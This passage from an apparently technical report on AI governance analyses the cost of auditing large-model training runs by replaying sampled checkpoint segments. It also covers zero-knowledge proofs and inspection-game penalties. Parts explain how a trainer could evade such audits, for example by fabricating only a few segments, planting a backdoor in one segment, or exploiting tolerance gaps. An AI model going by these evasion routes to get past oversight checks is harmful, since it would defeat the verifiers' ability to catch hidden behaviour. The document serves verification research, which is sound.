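| 2,500 | 80 | 281 | 37.5 PB | $8.1m | $6.5m | 21% |
| 5,000 | 40 | 290 | 75 PB | $4.2m | $13.1m | 24% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 294 | 150 PB | $2.1m | $26.2m | 40% |

So 80 steps would be a sensible length, and honest differences would also have less time to build up than over 200 steps.

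Because of the square root, errors in the assumptions have a less than proportional effect on the total. If storage cost a tenth as much, the best plan would have about 8,000 segments and the total would fall from 21 to 7.5 percent. With five inspectors, the best plan would have about 6,250 segments of 32 steps and the total would rise to 47 percent. The total would only slightly more than double for five times the replay work because the shorter segments would offset part of the increase.

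The target matters more than any of these prices. At f = 10 percent, the original 1,000 segments are close to the best choice, and the audit costs 7 percent as much as the training.

### Costs in OVIG

Su and colleagues measured their costs on one consumer graphics processor, an RTX 4090, and used the measurements to model a fine-tuning run of a million steps with a committee of five inspectors. These are their totals, as multiples of the compute for the same run without verification:

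| Steps per segment | 1% of segments audited | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.209 | 16.469 | 26.795 | 37.121 |
| 100 | 1.100 | 1.289 | 1.526 | 1.764 |
| 500 | 1.042 | 1.167 | 1.322 | 1.478 |
| 2,000 | 1.031 | 1.143 | 1.284 | 1.424 |

At a 5 percent share, longer segments reduce the overhead from more than 15 times the training compute to 14.3 percent of it. Storage falls from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB, and the evidence sent to each committee member falls from 8.83 TiB to 4.53 GiB.

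The committee's hours cover the replay, loading the checkpoints, checking the hashes, rebuilding the inputs, and computing and comparing the gradients. The totals also include the provider's work committing to the checkpoints, but not calibration or publishing the task.

The unverified run takes about 32.6 hours, inferred from the figures. Committing to a million separate states would therefore take about five times as much compute as the training, or a third of the overhead for one-step segments at a 5 percent share. The rest of the overhead is the committee's work, mostly loading and checking.

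Su and colleagues give 4.58 hours for the committee with 2,000-step segments at a 5 percent share, but it is unclear from the table whether this is a sum over the members. At the provider's speed, replaying 5 percent of the run would take one member 1.6 hours and five members a total of 8.1 hours, and the reported figure matches neither. If each of the five replayed at that speed, the overhead would be at least 25 percent instead of 14.3 percent, so a planner should allow for the higher figure.

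The audits in these columns also differ greatly in strength. Auditing 5 percent of segments means 500 draws when segments have 100 steps, but only 25 when they have 2,000. If the provider fabricated 1 percent of the run in whole segments, 500 draws would catch it 99.4 percent of the time and 25 draws only 23 percent. An inspector who cares about such a fabrication would do better to audit 1 percent of the 100-step segments, which gives 100 draws and a 64 percent chance of detection for an overhead of 10 percent instead of 14.3. Su and colleagues recommend 2,000-step segments because they choose the audited share together with a deposit that the provider stands to lose, rather than to reach a fixed detection probability.

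The extra storage for 100-step segments would be about 0.9 TiB, which is trivial only because the checkpoints are tiny. Su and colleagues trained 24.9 million parameters of a four-billion-parameter model with an optimizer that keeps no running averages, so each checkpoint is about 100 MB, or four bytes per trained parameter. Every step still has to run data through the whole model. A checkpoint of the illustrative run is 150,000 times larger. OVIG's storage figures are therefore a poor guide to full training of a large model, where storage can cost more than replay.

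### Costs in SciCheck

Nguyen and colleagues timed every stage of their scheme on one H100. For networks of about 300,000 parameters, the results were:

| Network | One retraining | Replaying ten segments | Whole verification | All checkpoints | Checkpoints with deletion after each epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics classifier | 24.8 s | 0.38 s | 51.6 s | 2,312 MB | 140 MB |
| Image classifier | 7.0 s | 0.88 s | 12.0 s | 292 MB | 60 MB |
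| Digit autoencoder | 6.2 s | 0.34 s | 14.6 s | 697 MB | 74 MB |

For the three networks, replaying the ten segments took 1.5, 12.6 and 5.5 percent as long as retraining. The segments made up about 1.5, 12 and 5 percent of the training steps, so replay time was nearly proportional to the number of steps replayed. This supports the first term of the cost formula, at least for models small enough that loading takes negligible time.

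The whole verification still took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining across all the sizes tested, because the inspector first trains a full reference run. SciCheck therefore saves no time over retraining, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged. They argued that retraining alone isn't enough to reach a verdict, since two honest runs with different starting weights produce different final models.

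Once an inspector has a reference run, checking each further submission under the same specification takes at most 1.4 seconds of replay plus a pass through the statistical screen. A laboratory that checks many similar small models could therefore spread the compute for the reference run across them, but this doesn't help with a frontier developer, which produces only one run of its kind.

### A check against Llama 3.1 405B

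Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is a useful test of the round numbers because Meta published its size, compute and hardware. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s. For their cost estimates, they round its chip time to 10 million hours and assume 100,000 steps.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Illustrative run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 1 trillion |
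| Operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.27 × 10²⁶ |
| H100-hours at full speed | 10.6 million | 35.3 million |
| Steps | 100,000 (assumed) | 200,000 |
| Checkpoint, at 15 bytes per parameter | 6.1 TB | 15 TB |

The illustrative run is two to three times as large as Llama's in most respects, which is plausible for a bigger model of the same kind. The costs match less well. At full speed and $2 an hour, Llama's training would have cost $21 million, but published estimates range from $60 million to $120 million. The estimates are higher because hardware operates well below full speed in real training and there are other expenses.

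A higher training cost makes storage relatively cheap. For a $100 million training run with 6.1 TB checkpoints, the best plan for f = 1 percent has about 5,000 segments of 20 steps. This plan costs around $11 million, or 11 percent of the training cost, compared with 21 percent in the illustrative run.

For many newer models, storing checkpoints costs more relative to training. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a small part of the network. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. It needs about a thirtieth of the compute of an ordinary trillion-parameter model on the same data, but its checkpoints are just as large. If the trainer had to keep them for 100 days, the cheapest audit for f = 1 percent would cost about as much as the training, so the trainer has to find a way to store less.

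### Keeping fewer checkpoints

By committing in stages and deleting undrawn checkpoints after each one, Nguyen and colleagues cut peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

Suppose the illustrative run's 10,000 segments are split into 20 five-day stages of 500 segments each. The inspector draws an average of about 15 segments per stage and uses roughly 430 chips to replay them while the next stage trains. The trainer then holds about 8 PB at a time instead of 150 PB. If it keeps each checkpoint for five days on average, storage costs about $130 per checkpoint instead of $2,500, and the whole audit costs 6 percent as much as the training.

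The saving depends on replaying the drawn segments promptly. If the trainer had to keep them until the end of the run, storage would rise to about 16 PB. With only 1,000 segments, about a quarter would be sampled. Each sampled segment needs two checkpoints, so the trainer would keep almost half of the full 15 PB.

If training repeats exactly, the trainer could instead save only some checkpoints and regenerate the others when the inspector draws them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* includes such an option, and lets the trainer isolate any layers that don't repeat exactly and save their state at every boundary. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that the trainer must commit to whatever else the rerun needs, such as the optimizer state, the position in the data, the random seeds and the order in which the chips add numbers.

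Suppose the trainer hashes all 10,000 checkpoints but saves only every fifth, which takes 30 PB, and regenerates the others when needed. To open a drawn segment, it has to rerun an average of three segments: two to reach the start and one to reach the end. For 294 draws, these reruns use 8.8 percent of the training run's compute. Including storage and the inspector's own replays, the audit costs about $13.6 million, only $1 million less than the best plan without regeneration. The main benefit of regeneration is that it moves most of the compute from the inspector's trusted cluster to the trainer's own chips.

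Making training exactly repeatable also slows it down. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s and compared the usual software with a deterministic version. The deterministic version was slower by 1.6 percent for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent for 4,096 and 8.2 percent for 8,192. In the illustrative run, slowdowns in this range would cost between $1.1 million and $5.8 million. The training comparison didn't include tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the work of each layer. The deterministic settings they tried for tensor parallelism reduced communication speed between chips by 64 to 89 percent, and they propose writing new software to avoid this loss.

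### How much overhead trainers would accept

Shavit thought trainers would comply much more readily with an overhead of 1 percent of their compute spending than with one of 20 percent. Governments could force companies to pay more, but he noted that in arms control the most stringent verification can make states less likely to comply. Cankaya's April 2026 research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, sets a target for the taps alone of less than 5 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, of the cost of the monitored compute. A looser goal of less than 10 percent, and again ideally less than 1 percent, has also been suggested for a complete inspection system.

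These are judgements about politics and business, and nobody has tested them. They still give a scale for the cost of replay. With the best segment length in each case, and the same prices as before, an audit of the illustrative run would cost:

| Smallest fabricated share to catch | Trainer keeps every checkpoint until the end | Trainer deletes undrawn checkpoints after each stage |
|---|---|---|
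| 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 21% | 6% |

None of these plans can detect a fabricated share as small as 1 percent, but the smallest share detectable with staged deletion is always below 10 percent. With a 5 percent budget, an inspector can look for skipped work that makes up about a twentieth of the run. Detecting a fabricated share of 1 percent would require cheaper storage, a lower detection probability or a larger budget.

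If the budget is too small, the inspector should change the storage arrangements before weakening the sample. Moving to staged deletion cuts the cost by more than two-thirds without changing the detection probability. Having fewer inspectors repeat each replay also saves money, but only works if the trainer and the other parties trust those who remain. The inspector should raise f only as a last resort, because that means accepting fabrications previously judged worth catching.

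### Proving sampled steps in zero knowledge

If the trainer could prove each sampled step with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing about the step except that it is correct, the inspector would need no trusted cluster and would never handle the checkpoints. But Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that producing such a proof takes about 500,000 times as much compute as the training being proved. At that rate, proving one step of the illustrative run would take 2.5 times as much compute as all 200,000 steps of training.

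Proofs are already practical for small parts of fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only small adapters added to a fixed model. It reports an average of 16.8 seconds to prove one step with 2,048 tokens, and 31.2 seconds when the adapters are twice as large. Checking each proof takes under 8 milliseconds on a laptop. At 16.8 seconds per step, a 10,000-step job would take 47 hours to prove in full, while a random sample of 294 steps would take 82 minutes.

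The more recent *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers larger models. Its proofs take 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Each proof covers the evaluation of a committed checkpoint on data that the auditor chooses after the commitment. It doesn't cover the gradient calculation or the optimizer's update, so it can't show that a particular training step took place and can't replace replay.

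Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that proofs of full training steps are possible at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. In their design, the trainer reruns the step on ordinary chips and proves only a sample of the arithmetic. The proof covers 4,605 random entries from each large matrix that a matrix multiplication produces. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 10²⁰. They estimate that this sampling reduces the work by a factor of around 100,000.

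A proof of one full step would then take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000. By their figures, the original step took about 100 chip-hours, so the proof takes about 70 times as much compute. Catching a fabricated share of 1 percent takes about 300 such proofs, which would cost $4.2 million, or roughly 4 percent of a $100 million budget.

That estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes that a step processes 2,048 tokens, whereas a step of a real run this size processes millions. Some of the sampled entries are sums over every token in the batch, so proving them for a complete step would take far more work, unless the inspector accepted proofs of only a small part of each batch.

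Their own proposal is cheaper because it includes only ten full-step proofs. The other checks are 10,000 proofs of single operations, 500 of single layers and 100 of six consecutive layers. The whole set costs about $326,000, or 0.33 percent of the budget. If 0.1 percent of the steps were fabricated, the 10,000 small proofs would almost certainly sample at least one of them, since about ten proofs on average would fall on fabricated steps. They would catch a trainer who invented whole steps, but would probably miss one who altered a single layer, because each proof checks only one of the thousands of operations in a step. If 1 percent of the steps were fabricated, the ten full-step proofs would have less than a 10 percent chance of detecting it.

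All of these figures are projections. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in the number formats that training chips use, even for a model with a million parameters. They call this the riskiest step in their plan and estimate that a working prototype of the whole system is about three years away. The trainer would also have an overhead of 2 to 10 percent throughout training, mainly from making the computation repeat exactly. An inspector with access to a trusted cluster can replay a sampled step using about as much compute as the original, so for now the reason to use proofs is secrecy rather than saving compute.

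## Setting penalties when sampling will miss some violations

Sampling is least likely to detect fabrication when the trainer fabricates very few segments. In the trillion-parameter run, 29 replays have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one fabricated segment if there are 100, but only a 2.9 percent chance if there is one. A large enough penalty might still deter a small fabrication, so the last step in planning an audit is deciding how large the penalty should be.

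### When cheating stops paying

Let p be the detection probability, G the trainer's gain if it cheats and escapes, and L its loss if the inspector catches it. Both are measured against what the trainer would have had by training honestly. On average, cheating is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L, so it doesn't pay when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

| Detection probability | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
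|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 2.9% | 33 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

Suppose a hidden behaviour is worth $10 million to the trainer and fits in one segment. With 29 replays, the trainer's loss if caught has to exceed $335 million to deter it. With 500 replays, the required loss falls to $10 million, but the extra 471 replays cost about $33 million. Relying on a heavy penalty instead of more replays saves money as long as everyone complies, but the penalty deters only up to the amount the trainer can pay. A $335 million fine deters a company worth $100 million no more than a $100 million fine would.

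A contractor who only wants to save compute is much easier to deter. Suppose the owner pays after the audit, the payment exceeds the cost of the run, and replay recognises every fabricated segment. Skipping D of the K segments saves D/K of the cost. Replaying one random segment catches this with probability D/K, and the contractor then loses the whole payment. One replay therefore makes skipping unprofitable on average, whatever D is, although some contractors might still take the risk. Larger penalties are mainly for trainers who have something to gain beyond the saved compute.

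### Inspection games

So far p has been fixed, but an inspector chooses how often to check, and the other side responds to that choice. Game theorists took up this problem in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspections. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban, while the other side may tamper with the population being sampled. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

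A small example shows how these games work. The inspector decides whether to replay a segment, and the trainer decides whether to fabricate it. A replay costs the inspector 1 and always gives the right verdict. An undetected fabrication costs the inspector 25, and a detected one costs 5 plus the replay. The trainer gains 10 if it escapes and loses 40 if it doesn't. Each cell gives the inspector's result first:

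| | Trainer is honest | Trainer fabricates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector replays | −1, 0 | −6, −40 |
| Inspector does not replay | 0, 0 | −25, +10 |

The game is in Nash equilibrium only when the inspector and the trainer each act at random, at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always replays, the trainer stays honest and the replays are wasted, so the inspector stops. The trainer then fabricates, which gives the inspector reason to start replaying again.

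The trainer is indifferent when the inspector replays with probability x such that 10 × (1 − x) = 40x, so x is 20 percent. The inspector is indifferent when the trainer fabricates with probability y such that 1 + 5y = 25y, so y is 5 percent. At these probabilities, the inspector loses 1.25 on average and the trainer breaks even.

In this game, each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, so a heavier penalty reduces inspections but not violations. Raising the trainer's loss from 40 to 90 halves the replay rate to 10 percent, but the trainer still fabricates 5 percent of the time. Halving the cost of a replay does halve the rate of fabrication.

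Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, solved a similar game for ticket checks on Munich's public transport. At equilibrium, inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. The share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so the fines exactly pay for the inspectors. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggested that one reason was that habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, so the checks weren't random.

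### Announcing the inspection rate

The inspector in the example can do much better by announcing a replay rate and keeping to it. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, pointed out that only the inspector can make such an announcement, because the other side has already promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break its word.

If the inspector announces a replay rate of 21 percent, the trainer's expected payoff from fabricating is 0.79 × 10 − 0.21 × 40 = −0.5, so it stays honest every time. The inspector's average loss falls from 1.25 to 0.21, because it runs some replays and suffers no violations. If the trainer believes the announcement, the penalty also begins to have its usual effect, since a heavier one lets the inspector deter fabrication with fewer replays.

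The trainer has to believe the announcement. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a hypothetical roulette wheel, or another device with verifiable odds, that decides whether an inspection takes place. An audit can make its announcement credible by publishing the number of draws and using a public source of randomness, so that everyone can work out which segments the inspector should replay.

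Von Stengel also analysed a game in which the inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over many periods and the inspected party can count them. If the inspector announces the probability of an inspection in each period, the inspected party complies until the inspections run out, then violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it wanted. Staged audits with a fixed total number of draws have the same weakness.

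### Adversaries who want to stay hidden

Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* studies a related problem in cryptography, where parties compute a result together without revealing their private data to one another. Earlier work had mostly assumed either that everyone follows the protocol, though some might try to learn more than they should from the messages, or that cheaters might do anything. The first assumption was often too optimistic, and protocols built on the second were usually too slow to use.

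Aumann and Lindell proposed a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this described many companies, institutions and governments, which would be embarrassed and lose reputation if exposed. A protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if it detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two disguised copies of the computation, and the other opens one at random to check it, so ε is 1/2. If the first party prepares ten copies and the other opens nine, ε rises to 9/10.

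In these terms, the deterrence factor of a replay audit is its detection probability, which depends on how many segments the trainer fabricates. Aumann and Lindell stressed that cheating can still succeed, and that some adversaries will weigh the risk of being caught against the benefit of cheating rather than avoid that risk entirely. The inspector therefore needs some idea of G and L, as well as the deterrence factor, to judge whether an audit deters anyone.

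They also warned against judging a protocol by the share of all attempts in which it catches cheating, because that share depends on how often people cheat. Someone who cheats once in a hundred attempts can't be caught cheating in more than one attempt in a hundred, however good the protocol is. An inspector who has caught 1 percent of trainers can't tell from that figure alone whether the audits are weak or violations are rare.

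Because the trainer committed to the record before the draw, anyone with access to the material can repeat a failed replay and confirm the result. This makes exposure more convincing and so raises L, although confidentiality may limit how many people can do so.

### The deposits in OVIG

Su and colleagues specify the penalty explicitly. The owner sets the payment aside in advance, and the provider puts down a deposit. If all the sampled segments pass, the provider receives the payment and gets its deposit back. If any fail, the owner withholds the payment and the provider loses some or all of the deposit, which must at least cover the committee's fee.

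The provider keeps whatever it saved on training even if the committee catches it. Honest training is therefore the better choice on average when

(p − h) × (payment + forfeited deposit) > saved training cost + (1 − p) × private value

Here h is the chance that the audit rejects an honest run, and the private value is whatever else the provider gains if the owner accepts the altered model. When h = 0, this condition is the same as the basic one, because L is the payment plus the deposit, minus the saved cost, and G is the saved cost plus the private value.

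Su and colleagues calculated deposits for their modelled run of a million steps. These are the figures for 2,000-step segments, with a final column that adds the 0.5 percent false-rejection rate from their own formula:

| Share of segments audited | Segments replayed | Committee's cost | Required deposit | Deposit if h = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | $1.24 | $2,435.68 | $4,870 |
| 5% | 25 | $6.20 | $493.09 | $547 |
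| 10% | 50 | $12.40 | $255.84 | $269 |
| 15% | 75 | $18.60 | $180.90 | $186 |

Each deposit in the published table equals $24.34 divided by the audited share, plus the committee's cost. The table doesn't list the detection probability, but this formula implies that it is 1 percent in the first row and 5 percent in the second. Those values are correct if the provider fabricated exactly one segment. The deposits are calculated without accounting for false rejections or counting the withheld payment as part of the penalty.

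The $24.34 is close to the cost of the whole training run, which is about $23 at the hourly rate implied by the committee's costs for one-step segments. The deposits are therefore large enough to deter a provider that saves nearly the entire cost of training but risks discovery in only one segment out of 500. No provider could save that much by skipping work in one segment. If a provider fabricated ten segments, an audit of 5 percent would catch it about 40 percent of the time, and a deposit of about $66 would cover the same gain.

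The deposits are much less effective against a provider with a private motive. At a detection probability of 5 percent, a deposit of $493 deters a hidden change worth up to about $26 to the provider, or slightly more once the withheld payment is included. Deterring a change worth $10,000 takes a deposit of about $190,000 on a $23 training job. Few honest providers would tie up that much money, so an owner who fears sabotage would do better to audit a much larger share of the segments.

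### False alarms

When an audit sometimes fails honest trainers, honesty loses part of its advantage. Under the basic condition, the penalty now has to satisfy

(p − h) × L > (1 − p) × G

where p includes every way a dishonest run can fail, even by a false alarm. At p = 5 percent, the loss has to be 21 times the gain if h is 0.5 percent, and 45 times if h is 2.9 percent. If honest runs fail as often as dishonest ones, no penalty deters.

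Large penalties also make each false alarm more harmful. To deter a $10 million gain with p = 5 percent and h = 0.5 percent, the loss has to exceed $211 million. An honest trainer then loses about $1.06 million per audit on average, and will either add this to its price or refuse the audit. Investigating a failed replay before imposing the penalty lowers h, so it is worth a good deal of effort.

False alarms also affect the inspector's choices. In a second game by Avenhaus, they harm both the state and the verification authority. If the state always complies, the authority can only lose by verifying, so full compliance is no longer an equilibrium, and the state violates with some small probability. Avenhaus then changed the rules so that the authority always verifies and announces how sensitive its test will be. A more sensitive test causes more false alarms but misses fewer violations. The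 authority does best by choosing the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state gains nothing by violating, and the state then complies. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the same principle to inspections over time. For replay, this principle is a reason to publish the tolerance as well as the number of draws, as OVIG does.

### From firms to states

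The basic condition applies to states as well as companies. Avenhaus's simpler version, which leaves out false alarms, puts it in another form: a state complies if the chance of missing a violation is below 1 / (1 + d/b), where d is the state's gain from an undetected violation and b is the sanction for a detected one. The condition is difficult to apply because d and b are hard to know.

States don't put down deposits, so other governments have to agree on a punishment after the fact. They may doubt the evidence, accept the excuse of a hardware fault, or need the violator's cooperation on something else. Suppose the detection probability p is 50 percent and they punish only one detected violation in five. If detection ends the violator's gain even without punishment, the sanction has to be worth five times the gain to deter a violation, whereas a sanction equal to the gain would be enough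 if every detected violation were punished. If the violator loses its gain only when punished, the sanction has to be worth nine times the gain.

The gain from a violation may also be too large for any realistic sanction to offset. If a government believes that one successful violation would bring a lasting military advantage worth 100 times the worst sanction, the condition requires p to exceed 99 percent. To catch a single fabricated segment with that probability, the inspector must replay more than 990 of the 1,000 segments, so the penalty barely reduces the amount of replay needed.

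Other states may be able to reduce the gain instead. If they would resume their own restricted training after detecting a violation, a violator could expect a short lead at most, so the time until detection matters. In Avenhaus's third model, a thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds any violation, and the state's gain grows with the time until discovery. If the sanction outweighs a full year's gain, the state complies even without earlier inspections. Keeping training records for later re-examination could have a similar effect, but only if the violation does no irreversible harm in the meantime.

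Avenhaus mentioned that officials often object to models in which a state that has ratified a treaty might break it. He replied that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by breaking the treaty.

I would be a mistake to read the condition as a prediction about any particular government, though.

### When violations have to be repeated

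A low detection probability is less worrying if the violator has to take the risk many times. With a 20 percent chance of detection per run, the chance of catching at least one of ten independent violations is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 percent

If the trainer gains nothing until all ten violations have succeeded, the required loss falls from four times the gain to 0.12 times. This could apply to a hidden project that needs chip time from ten declared runs.

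Repetition helps the inspector much less if each violation produces its own gain. With a 20 percent chance of detection each time, a trainer who continues until caught succeeds four times on average, for a total gain of 4G. The loss therefore has to exceed 4G, the same as for a single violation. The inspector will probably catch this trainer eventually, but the trainer may still gain overall unless the penalty cancels its earlier gains.

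The 89 percent figure also assumes that the ten audits are independent. Suppose detection is 20 percent because the comparison recognises only one in five kinds of tampering. A trainer who uses one of the other four kinds passes all ten audits, so if a trainer picks one kind at random and sticks to it, the chance of catching them is still 20 percent after ten runs. Drawing fresh random segments for each run makes the choice of segments independent, but it doesn't fix a weakness in the comparison's tolerance.

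A trainer who wants only one backdoor in one model can stop after the first success, with an 80 percent chance of never being found out. Violations can also differ in value, as in von Stengel's example of a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the last theft is the most valuable because it completes a bomb. His model allows for such unequal rewards, and the inspector's best schedule stays the same however many violations the other side intends. He proved that this holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. A flat fine that deters the early thefts may be far too small to deter the last one.

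### Inspectors who skip the checks

An announced replay rate deters violations only if the inspector replays segments at that rate. Von Stengel noted that an inspector who isn't bound by the announcement would stop inspecting once the other side complied. In the small game, the inspector saves 1 by skipping a replay and loses nothing until the trainer notices.

Audit results would barely reveal that an inspector had skipped the work. Suppose one trainer in 100 cheats, and a proper audit catches half of the cheats. An inspector who replays nothing and passes everyone gives the right verdict 99 percent of the time, compared with 99.5 percent for one who does all the work and raises no false alarms.

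OVIG's rules set the committee's fee at no less than its costs, but a member who votes to accept without replaying anything could collect the fee without doing the work. Blockchain researchers call this problem the verifier's dilemma. When the provider is honest, that vote also agrees with the majority. Su and colleagues assume that most members follow the procedure. They leave payment details to existing systems and cite one proposal based on peer prediction, which pays checkers according to how their reports compare with one another's. A simple bonus for agreement wouldn't be enough, because members who all vote to accept without checking would earn it too.

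The inspectors' reports should therefore contain something that only a replay can produce. Each inspector could submit a sealed fingerprint of the weights at a randomly chosen step inside the segment, where the trainer's record has no checkpoint. If training repeats exactly, all diligent inspectors will submit matching fingerprints. Otherwise, they can submit a sample of the weights, to be compared within the tolerance. Inspectors could still defeat this check by sharing their answers, so the inspectors should work for different parties.

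Another remedy is to test the inspectors with segments known to be false. If 5 percent of the segments they receive are tests, an inspector who passes 29 segments without replaying them has a 77 percent chance of approving at least one test. The deterrence condition then applies to the inspector. Skipping 29 replays saves about $2.1 million, so a penalty of a little over $600,000 is enough to make skipping them unprofitable on average. Separate staff have to check the fingerprints, because the test segments won't match the trainer's commitment and inspectors who saw the mismatch would know which segments were tests.
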